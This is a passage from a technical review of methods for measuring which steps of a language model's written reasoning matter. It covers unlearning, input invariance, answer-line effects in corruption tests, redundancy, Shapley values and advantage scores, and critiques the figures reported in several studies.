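Tutek and colleagues also report that answers changed more often when unlearning was more effective, with a correlation of 0.89, and take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. General damage to the model would produce the same correlation. There does seem to be an effect, since unlearning the real step changed answers more often than either control on all four datasets, but it is much smaller than the original figures suggest. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the difference was smaller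 still.

Unlearning is also a narrower test than resampling. It tests whether the knowledge in a step supports the answer a model gives *without* reasoning, and it uses only questions on which the model gives the same answer with or without it. That excludes the problems for which a model needs its written reasoning, which are the ones where step scores would be most useful.

### Verdict

Inserted mistakes, handwritten sentences and unlearning have the same problem. Each can change an answer, or fail to change it, for reasons that have little to do with the step being studied.

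Retraining is impractical for scoring reasoning steps, because training a new reasoning model for every set of deleted steps would take far too much compute. Resampling serves the same purpose for steps that the model could plausibly have written differently, with the advantage that it keeps the inputs natural without replacing the model. For steps that the model almost always writes, resampling gives a score that is either near zero or very noisy, and researchers have to go back to deletion and its ambiguities. Studies that use a similarity filter should therefore report how many rollouts passed it for each step.

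ROAR's other safeguard, comparison with a ranking that does not depend on the model, is easy to adapt to reasoning steps. In unlearning experiments, the equivalent control is to unlearn an unrelated step. Without it, a result is weak evidence of whether the model relied on the step being tested.

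## Input invariance and the effect of where the answer is written

Deleting or corrupting part of an input tests whether importance scores respond to a change that should matter. Scores should also stay the same after a change that can't matter. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) calls this requirement input invariance and shows that several popular attribution methods violate it.

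### Shifting every input by a constant

Suppose each unit in a network's first layer computes z = w·x + b, where x is the input, w holds the weights and b is a constant called the bias. Now add the same vector m to every input and change the bias to b − w·m. The unit computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is what it computed before. Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output is the same for every image. The gradient is also the same, because the weights haven't changed.

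A single-unit model with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0 maps the input (1, 1) to 2 − 1 = 1. If the input is shifted by (0, 3) to (1, 4) and the bias is changed to 3 to compensate, the output is still 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. The gradient is (2, −1) in both cases, but gradient times input changes from (2, −1) to (2, −4). After the shift, the larger contribution in magnitude comes from the second component instead of the first.

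Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on a small network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, and built a second network with adjusted biases. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and a related method called PatternNet gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient times input failed the test, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution.

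For integrated gradients, the result depended on the reference input. In a linear model, the method scores each input as its weight times its difference from the reference. With a reference of (0, 0), the example's scores change to (2, −4), as before. If the reference moves with the data to (0, 3), the scores stay at (2, −1).

A reference of all zeros therefore failed on the digits. A black image passed, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which fell by 1 along with every other value. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead, no single value could match the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference from how the inputs and outputs vary together, passed both tests, since adding a constant doesn't affect that variation. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an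 image, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

They also showed that someone could exploit this weakness. They drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input display it. The network classified the digits as before, but the heatmaps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients, with either reference point, showed a cat.

The methods that failed correctly compared each image with an input of zero, but zero means black in the first network and white in the second. The heatmap doesn't show what the image was compared with, and there may be no natural choice. Picard and colleagues gave a classifier images made up entirely of a supposedly neutral replacement, and it confidently predicted a class for most kinds of replacement.

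Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is faithful. Guided backpropagation passes because it depends only on the weights and activations, which the two networks share. Yet its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights.

### Harmless changes to a reasoning trace

The algebra applies literally only to scores computed from numerical embeddings. Someone could add a constant to every embedding in a language model and subtract it again before the first layer. The model would write the same text, but gradient times embedding and integrated gradients with a zero embedding as the reference would give its steps different scores. Scores from the plain gradient, attention, deletion and resampling would stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues warn that such errors are harder to notice in language than in images, where people can at least see the object in the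 picture.

For text, the counterpart is an edit that should leave the important reasoning unchanged. A researcher could reword a step, split it in two, merge it with the next one, or move the line that states the answer. Unlike the shift, these edits might change the model's behavior, so the researcher has to check for that first.

The answer line has received the most attention. A model can copy that line, so if it answers 20 after someone changes the end of the pens trace to "The answer is 20", this doesn't show whether the model needed the calculations.

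### Removing the answer line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much this affects corruption studies. Most experiments used worked solutions to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operators, adding one to numbers, and changing words such as "plus" to "minus". A model then read the solution and gave an answer.

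Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of problems correctly when given the intact solution and 6% when given no solution. Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third reduced it to 21%. On their own, these results would suggest that the last steps contribute most to the answer.

Garcia then replaced only the answer line with a sentence that contained no answer. On 300 problems, corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy by just 4 points, from 96% to 92%. Corrupting the middle third lowered it by 6.3 points.

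Garcia reports the 76-point loss for both the 300 matched problems and a set of 100, so it is unclear how many problems the figure covers. The reported p-value of 0.022 is for a test of whether the remaining 4-point loss differs from zero, not from the 76-point loss. But the gap between the two losses is so large that neither issue undermines the main finding for this model.

The results for other models are less uniform. The table gives accuracy on intact solutions and the percentage-point change after corrupting their last third.

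| Model | Problems | Intact, with answer line (%) | Change | Intact, without answer line (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | GSM8K | 97.0 | −76.0 | 96.0 | −4.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 34.0 | −21.0 | 90.0 | +2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | GSM8K | 60.6 | −59.5 | 27.3 | +11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | MATH | 69.0 | −63.0 | 54.0 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | −2.7 |
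| Qwen 2.5-14B | GSM8K | 93.0 | −17.0 | 90.0 | −2.0 |

Five of the six models fit the pattern. Qwen3-8B does not, because corruption did no harm with the answer line and a little without it. This difference is in the wrong direction, although Garcia counts it as support.

The sentence that replaced the answer line also had side effects. An earlier version, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", made Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 answers out of 100. With the more neutral sentence used in the table, its accuracy on intact solutions still fell by more than half. Garcia attributes the drop to the missing answer. But in another experiment, the same model was right 94% of the time when it read the reasoning without an answer line, even though a header before the reasoning stated a wrong answer. The substitute sentence is therefore a more likely cause, and deleting the answer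 line without replacing it would be better.

Garcia compared the two formats on the 76 problems that Qwen 2.5-7B solved in both. Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and 11 points without it. This is reassuring, although the comparison covers only a quarter of the problems.

### A wrong answer after correct reasoning

A more direct test keeps the correct reasoning but changes the answer line to a wrong answer. If a model relies on the reasoning, the changed line should not affect its answer.

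| Model | Problems tested | Accuracy, correct line (%) | Accuracy, wrong line (%) | Gave the wrong line's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 97 | 28 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 500 | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 96 | 94 | 1 |

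The effect almost disappears at 32 billion parameters. The decline looks more sudden in the table than it is, because the tests on the two 7B models used a more forceful wrong line. The 100% figure also counts an answer of −260 as 260. It falls to 30% under strict counting, although accuracy is zero either way. With the same wording at all three sizes, Qwen 2.5 gave the wrong line's answer on 59% of problems at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. The three 14B models differ considerably, so size isn't the only factor.

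Training on reasoning traces didn't prevent the problem, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B followed the wrong line 98% of the time. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, doesn't seem to cause it either, since Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line more often before that training (90%) than after it (59%).

Garcia also claims that the effect of the answer line on *corruption* tests disappears at 32B. The evidence is that corrupting any third of a solution without an answer line lowered that model's score by at most 2 points. But corrupting the last third of such a solution also had little effect on most of the smaller models, and Garcia gives no corresponding result for the 32B model with the answer line in place.

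A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct | 100 | 40 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Corrupted | 95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | Corrupted | 99 | 5 |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, and estimates the effect of the reasoning at 1 to 5 points. This holds only when the answer line is correct. When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. These models do use the reasoning, but this is hard to detect when the answer line is correct.

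### Solutions with no answer line

Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions never state the answer. The first steps name the quantities in the question, and the later steps calculate with them. Corrupting the first third of each solution lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%.

With no answer line, the corruption test found the steps that all the others depended on. Garcia takes this as further evidence that corruption tests find where the answer is written, but that doesn't follow, because the first third contains the quantities and not the answer. The result is more encouraging than Garcia's reading of it.

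Adding an answer line to these solutions brought the problem back. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 17% to 57% with a correct line and fell to zero with a wrong one. The line's position also mattered. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer on 59% of problems when the line came last, but on only 2% when the line appeared in a header before the question.

Garcia proposes three controls for corruption studies:

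- **Question only.** Ask the question without any reasoning. If the model does about as well, corrupting the reasoning can't show what the model needs from it.
- **Answer location.** Record where the solutions state the answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
- **All positions.** Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

The second control is the crucial one. Garcia's original test of Qwen 2.5-3B already satisfied the other two, and its result was still misleading.

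### Reading a finished trace and writing a new one

In all these experiments, the model reads a finished solution. When it writes its own, the answer line usually doesn't exist until most of the reasoning is done. To study models as they write, Garcia stopped two of them after each step and asked for the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% when it finished. The 7B model improved similarly, from 2% to 49%. The models could rarely give the right answer early, so the written steps seem to have helped them reach it.

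Yet when given 147 of its own correct solutions with a wrong answer line attached, the 3B model returned the wrong answer 69% of the time. A model can therefore depend on its reasoning to produce an answer without using that reasoning when the solution is supplied as input.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found another difference between reading and writing. They gave newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families multiple-choice questions with finished reasoning. In one set of 1,500 trials, accuracy was 49.9% with the question alone, 84.2% with the reasoning, and 83.5% with its sentences shuffled. A model writing the pens trace has to work out 24 before it can subtract 5, but a model reading the trace can use the two steps in either order.

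Wang and Wei also deleted every sentence that declared the answer. This made no measurable difference on two datasets and lowered accuracy by about half a point on a third. As they cut more from the end of the reasoning, accuracy fell smoothly, with no sudden drop when they removed the conclusion. These results need not contradict Garcia, because Qwen 2.5-3B also did almost as well without the answer line. A model may not need a correct answer line and still be misled by a wrong one. Wang and Wei didn't test a wrong final line. In their nearest test, they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong option, and the models chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time.

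Resampling avoids most of this problem because it samples what the model would write from each point in the trace. Once the pens trace reaches "24 − 5 = 19", nearly every rollout will end in 19, so "The answer is 19" has an advantage of about zero. A high advantage for the answer line means that the answer was undetermined until the model wrote it. Du and colleagues found this pattern in a small model's incorrect responses, where the final answer was the type of step that most often caused a large change in the probability of that answer. They suggest that without its "thinking" mode, the model often invents a wrong answer at the end.

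Deleting the last line may not be enough for free-form reasoning, where the answer can appear much earlier. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about 36% of traces contained the correct answer in their first fifth, even when the models were trained on reasoning written without seeing the answer. Some of these matches could be coincidences, for example when the answer is a small number that also occurs in the question. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) describes how to find the first segment that contains the correct answer, by searching for the number or asking another language model. Studies of step importance could use this method to record whether the answer had appeared before each step.

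### Does influence fall or rise near the end?

Two studies of similar maths problems reached almost opposite conclusions about late steps. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report that steps have little or no useful influence after 70% to 85% of the trace. In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) report that the last step usually matters most.

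Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matching brackets, logical inference and GSM8K. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and measured the model's margin, which is the gap between its score for the correct answer's first token and its score for the best alternative. A step's influence is the percentage by which the margin fell:

influence = 100 × (original margin − corrupted margin) / |original margin|

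The "reasoning horizon" is defined as the step with the highest average influence, excluding the first step. Every curve has a highest point, so finding one doesn't show that reasoning stops mattering there. By the step counts reported with the results, only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85% of the trace, and two are at the last step.

They report no control for where the answer first appears, and their example traces end with the answer. In the pens trace, changing "24 − 5 = 19" to "24 − 5 = 21" and cutting everything after it would probably make the model confident in 21 and so give that step a very high score. Corrupting the check that follows would leave the 19 in place and have little effect. The horizon may therefore just be the step that first states the result. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a late step can score low because the earlier steps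 were already sufficient.

Ferrao and colleagues used ContextCite to score the reasoning steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving GSM8K problems in five languages. For each solution, ContextCite removed 32 random combinations of steps and recorded how probable the original answer remained. It then fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which steps are present, and used each step's coefficient as its score. The last step scored highest most often in all five languages.

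This study controls for the answer line by making the model write its steps first and the answer on a separate line, then scoring only the steps. But the last step usually contains the final calculation, so it often states the answer anyway. The study does not test how much of that step's score comes from the calculation and how much from having the answer there to copy.

Discarding solutions that did not follow the required format removed 46% of the English ones. In Bengali, solutions averaged only 1.04 steps, so the last step was usually the only one. A version of the model trained on reasoning traces relied less on the last step, which ranked first in 42% of its Chinese solutions, compared with 81% for the original model.

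Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two methods remove different steps. ContextCite can remove the last step and keep the others. Ye and colleagues remove the last step every time they corrupt an earlier one, so an early step's score includes the loss of everything after it. Neither pattern is good evidence of where in a trace the reasoning happens. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same traces and mark the first step that states the answer.

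### Where one step ends and the next begins

Importance scores also depend on how researchers divide the trace into steps. *TRACES* (2026) lists four approaches: splitting at tokens or sentences, splitting at paragraphs, making the model write special markers between steps, and prompting a model to divide the text. It finds no consensus on what a step is. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that validation of these choices "remains limited".

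Apparently nobody has tested how much step-importance scores depend on where a trace is divided into steps. The closest evidence concerns other measures. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labeled the types of thinking in 100 traces, first by paragraph and then by sentence. The average number of units rose from 112 to 182, but no type's share changed by more than about 6 percentage points. This suggests that the mix of labels depends little on the divisions, but it doesn't show whether the same passages would score as most important.

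*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) shows how splitting a solution into steps can go badly wrong. The study measured how uncertain a model's answer was after each step. Its prompt asked for each step on a new line, but its software looked for blank lines, so it treated a solution that followed the instructions as a single step. For one model, this excluded 185 of 1,319 problems. In 65 of 67 sampled completed solutions, the software also left the segment that stated the answer out of the final measurement. The researchers had planned to test other ways of splitting solutions but did not.

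For some scores, we can calculate the effect of merging two steps. Suppose the chance of the right answer is 60% before the plan in the pens trace, 70% after its first half and 95% after its second. The halves have advantages of 10 and 25 points, and the whole plan has an advantage of 35. The middle value cancels, so a merged step's advantage equals the sum of its parts' advantages wherever the trace is divided, apart from sampling noise. This is the nearest equivalent to the gradient staying the same when a constant is added to the input.

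The labels researchers give those advantages can still change when steps are merged. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changes the chance of the outcome by more than 10 percentage points. Two consecutive steps that each raise the chance by 6 points would miss that threshold separately but pass it as one step. If one step raised the chance by 30 points and the next lowered it by 30, the merged step would show no change.

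Gradient scores of the kind Nikankin and colleagues use are not additive, because they take the square root of the summed squares. Two neighbouring steps with scores of 3 and 4 become one step with a score of 5 when merged. A third step with a score of 4.5 would rank first before the merger and second after it. KL divergences are not additive in general either. Rescoring existing traces by sentence and by paragraph would take little compute and would show whether the same passages rank highest both times.

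### Verdict

The failure recurs in corruption tests on finished solutions, where moving or removing one line can change which part of the reasoning seems to matter. The evidence is strong for several models with up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model almost never followed a wrong answer line, and Garcia tested no larger models, so it isn't clear how much this affects today's leading models.

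The original safeguard applies directly only to scores that multiply gradients by embeddings, and studies that use those scores should report their reference input. For other scores, a useful equivalent is to repeat the analysis after deleting statements of the answer, and again after dividing the trace into steps differently. Advantage scores need these checks least because they measure the model as it writes, and the scores of consecutive steps add up to the score of the combined step.

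## Redundant evidence: when every part scores zero

Removing one part at a time also fails when parts are redundant, even if every shortened input looks natural. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a photograph contains at least one dog and 0 otherwise, and this photograph contains two. Covering either dog leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both dogs a score of 0, even though each is enough by itself and covering both would reduce the output to 0.

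The Shapley value, a rule from the economics of cost sharing, avoids this result. It averages each part's contribution over every order of adding the parts, which is how it split the credit for min(x₁, x₂) evenly. Here, whichever dog is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each dog comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½.

### Saturation

Gradients also give both dogs a score of 0. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the corresponding dog is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and let the output be f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). With both dogs visible, x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A tiny change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0.

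Integrated gradients starts from the reference input (0, 0) and increases both inputs together. The sum reaches the cap halfway along the path, so the output's slope with respect to each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the rest. The average slope is ½ and each input moves by 1, so each dog gets a score of ½.

Researchers call this flattening of the output "saturation". Sundararajan and colleagues criticise gradients using the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has the same problem with a single input. They argue that saturation makes gradient maps highlight irrelevant features in practice. Integrated gradients can't give both dogs zero, because completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output with both dogs and the output with neither, which is 1.

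Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate saturation with a similar small network, which passes 1 − x₁ − x₂ through a ReLU and subtracts the result from 1. Their method, DeepLIFT, replaces a unit's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output falls by 1. DeepLIFT therefore uses a ratio of ½ where the gradient would use 0, and each input gets a score of ½. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can score the same inputs differently in two networks that compute the same function.

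These halves hide an important difference. The table compares the two dogs with the function x₁ · x₂, which equals 1 only when both parts are present.

| Measure | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Output with one part alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

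A Shapley value of ½ can mean either that a part is replaceable or that the output depends on it completely. A researcher has to remove the parts separately and together to tell these cases apart.

### Questions reduced to a single word

The results of removing many parts together can also be hard to interpret. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input and rescored the remaining words, as long as the prediction stayed the same. They also searched several orders of deletion to find the shortest possible inputs. They tested models that answered questions about a text or an image, and models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The inputs shrank to an average of about two words, and the models' confidence barely fell.

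A model correctly answered a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was shortened to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Shortened inputs hurt people's performance, though. Their score on questions about a text fell from 81 to 32 out of 100.

Shrinking the Tesla question to "did" doesn't show that "did" was the reason for the answer. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the models hadn't been trained to be unsure about fragments. When they trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, accuracy on normal inputs stayed about the same, but the average length of a shortened question about a text rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". A small set of words can therefore be sufficient either because it contains the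 evidence or because the model is confident about almost any input.

The experiment also shows how much a word's score depends on the other words present. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one stage, but after one more deletion it was the least important. Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out can't detect a problem that appears only after several deletions.

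### The limits of scores that add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores that add up to the output can be useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. Two models with a single input x show why. Suppose x is 1 and its reference value is 0. The first model always outputs 0. The second outputs |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1 but is increasing at x = 1. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference, so x scores 0 in both models, although only the second model's output depends on x.

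The theorem concerns one feature of one input. Someone wants to use its score to decide between two ways in which the output might vary as the feature moves within an interval around its current value. The theorem has these conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, meet this condition.
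- The feature varies continuously and can move beyond both ends of the interval, and the reference has some probability of lying outside it.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, every test that uses only the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

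where specificity and sensitivity are the test's lowest chances of being right over all the models that behave in each way. A coin toss achieves equality, so no such test can guarantee a better result than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and a method could still do well on the models people train. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

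The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, because leave-one-out scores need not add up to the output. It also doesn't apply directly to steps that are simply present or absent, because the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. But the two-dog example shows the difficulty for such steps. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it many times to find out, which is good advice for reasoning traces too.

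### One sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied leave-one-out to the written reasoning of 16 models on up to six tasks. They asked each model to think step by step and split its response into sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share that recover the answer when the model sees only that sentence along with the question. They combine the two as

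SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

where SLRC stands for Step-Level Reasoning Capacity. The table gives results for grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and for labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Maths: necessary (%) | Maths: sufficient (%) | Reviews: necessary (%) | Reviews: sufficient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 16.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8 | 88.7 | 14.8 | 91.4 |
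| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3 | 5.7 | 39.8 | 44.3 |
| o4-mini | 87.5 | 1.7 | 88.3 | 1.6 |

Basu and Chakraborty found that Kimi's accuracy on maths problems was 96% with step-by-step reasoning and 2% when they asked for an immediate answer, so they do not conclude that its reasoning was useless. They class such cases as "scaffolding", where reasoning raises accuracy by more than 20 points but at most 20% of steps are necessary. They call reasoning "decorative" only when at most 20% of steps are necessary and it does not raise accuracy by more than 20 points.

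This distinction is sensible because asking for an immediate answer removes all the steps at once, which can reveal a dependence that single deletions miss. Of the 22 combinations of model and task they classified this way, 9 were decorative, 6 were scaffolding and 7 were genuine, meaning that reasoning helped and individual steps mattered. Their broader conclusion that most of the models produce decorative reasoning goes further than these counts support.

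The decorative class can include reasoning that a model used. A film review and a written analysis of it can each be enough to determine the answer, like the two dogs. Removing the analysis then doesn't change the answer, but the model may still have relied on it when both were there.

Basu and Chakraborty consider redundancy and reject it. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4 has a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, which they say implies an absurd 1,000 routes or more. But the inequality implies *at most* 1,000. Two complete routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, since removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

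Their experiment with invented reviews suggests that redundancy affects the scores. When a review contained one clear cue, 3% of Claude Opus's steps and 8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were necessary. When it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figures rose to 35% and 28%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflict makes these models reason. But conflict also makes steps harder to replace, because sentences that agree can replace one another, while removing one side of an argument can change the answer.

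Some of the figures also point to a problem with how the study collected answers. The film-review prompts always included the review, but with that and one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time. A coin toss would match it half the time. Empty or unreadable responses would explain such a low rate. If the study counted them as changed answers, they would also inflate o4-mini's necessity score of 88%.

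Kimi's 3% accuracy when it answers immediately about a review is just as implausible. Basu and Chakraborty tried three versions of the immediate-answer prompt, and they take Kimi's score of 0% with each as proof that the model needs to reason. But a model that couldn't judge reviews at all would still be right about half the time. On maths problems, if the problem and a single sentence were enough for Kimi 91% of the time, it is hard to see why it would score only 2% with the problem alone. The 94-point gain from reasoning is therefore doubtful as well.

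OpenAI does not release o4-mini's raw reasoning, so the tested sentences came from the visible response, which the model wrote after reasoning privately. The model could also reason privately again before answering each test prompt. For models that hide their reasoning, these scores apply to the visible explanation and provide no evidence about which hidden steps mattered.

### Fitting a line to the deletions

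Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine the results of many deletions. Their method, AttriCoT, predicts how probable each step of a trace is from which earlier steps, and which parts of the question, are present:

log-probability of step t ≈ γₜ + Σₛ βₛₜ · zₛ

Here zₛ is 1 if part s is present and 0 if it has been deleted, βₛₜ is the importance of part s for step t, and γₜ is a constant. The log-probability is an average over the step's tokens. By default, AttriCoT deletes each part in turn, runs the model on what remains, and finds the scores by linear regression. Each run shows the effect of a deletion on every later step, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. AttriCoT-2x adds an equal number of runs that each delete a random pair of parts.

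Suppose either of two earlier steps is enough to give a later quantity its full value of 1. The leave-one-out data contain three results, all equal to 1. The regression fits them perfectly with a constant of 1 and two scores of 0, and it wrongly predicts 1 when both steps are gone. Adding the run without either step, where the true value is 0, changes the best fit to

¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂

Both steps now get credit, but every prediction is off by ¼. If both steps were needed, the best fit would be −¼ + ½z₁ + ½z₂, which gives the steps the same scores as before. An additive model can't represent "either step is enough" or "both steps are needed" because each requires a term for the combination, z₁z₂. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations and leave-one-out deletions limit their method.

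A random sample of pairs is also unlikely to include the right ones. A trace of 144 sentences contains 10,296 pairs, and 144 extra runs would test only 1.4% of them.

Wei and colleagues evaluated AttriCoT with four reasoning models and five datasets. For each step, they removed the highest-ranked earlier parts, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. They compared this drop with the drop when parts were ranked by Bogdan and colleagues' attention blocking, using the stronger of two ways to calculate that ranking. AttriCoT did better in 19 of 20 comparisons and lost the other, on logic puzzles, by a tiny margin. Its lead was 3% to 19% on GSM8K, 9% to 21% on three other datasets, and less than 4% on logic puzzles. Adding the random pairs improved the results by about 1% at most.

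This evaluation favours AttriCoT because both delete text and measure log-probability, while attention blocking does neither. The evaluation shows that scores from single deletions can identify groups of steps that matter together. But it can't reveal a redundant pair that AttriCoT has missed, because both steps would rank low and the test removes only steps that rank high.

### Changing the context around a step

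Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure each step twice. They corrupt a step by making small random changes to its numbers, stop the trace there, and record the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning. The first effect, N, is the difference between the original step and the corrupted one when the earlier steps are intact. The second, S, is the same difference when all the earlier steps are corrupted too. The True Thinking Score averages their sizes:

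TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

If an earlier step already supplies the same result, N is about 0 but S can be close to 1, so averaging them gives the step a score of about ½ instead of 0. With only two parts, this average is the Shapley value, because the parts can be added in only two orders. In a longer trace, the score covers only two of the many possible contexts. It also measures only the effect on the immediate answer, so it can miss the importance of a plan that affects the answer through later calculations.

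Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. By that standard, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on the MATH problems were decorative. The researchers describe the score as a probe rather than a definitive test of what a model uses.

They also tested the low-scoring steps as a group. In Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This result is much better evidence than the individual scores that the low-scoring steps were dispensable. But the remaining half may include statements of the answer, so a stronger test would delete those too and compare the result with removing a random half.

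A smaller model trained on the shortened traces kept its 88% accuracy on MATH while its average response length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of a third, although Zhao and colleagues report it as 66%.

Gao (2023), in *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, suggested using the full Shapley value to study how information moves through a trace. One reader objected that Shapley values add parts in any order, while the order of text matters. The objection is only partly right, because the calculation can add steps in any order and still keep them in their original order on the page. But many of the resulting texts would have gaps that the model would never have left, such as a subtraction without the multiplication it depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about images.

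The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Five steps have 32 possible subsets, but 30 steps have more than a billion. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling to reduce the computation needed to estimate Shapley values for mathematical expressions. It scores expressions in the worked examples in a prompt, rather than steps in a model's own trace.

### Steps the model would have written anyway

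A step's advantage, the change in the probability of an outcome once the model has written it, can be zero even if no other step contains the same information. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression. To evaluate "(A or B) and C", a model might first work out "A or B". Suppose it gets this part right with probability p. It then reaches the correct final answer with probability r if this part is right and w if it is wrong. Before the step, its chance of success is pr + (1 − p)w. After writing the correct value, its chance is r, so the advantage is

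r − [pr + (1 − p)w] = (1 − p)(r − w)

If the final answer depends completely on this step, r is 1 and w is 0. But if the model gets the step right 99% of the time, the advantage is only 0.01. As p approaches 1, the advantage approaches zero, however necessary the step is.

Du and colleagues argue that this is not a flaw, because the step gives no new information about what the model will do. That is reasonable if the aim is to find where an outcome was decided. But treating the step as unnecessary would be a mistake, since a wrong value there would have changed the answer. Du and colleagues also note that advantage is most informative on problems that a model sometimes gets wrong, where p is well below 1.

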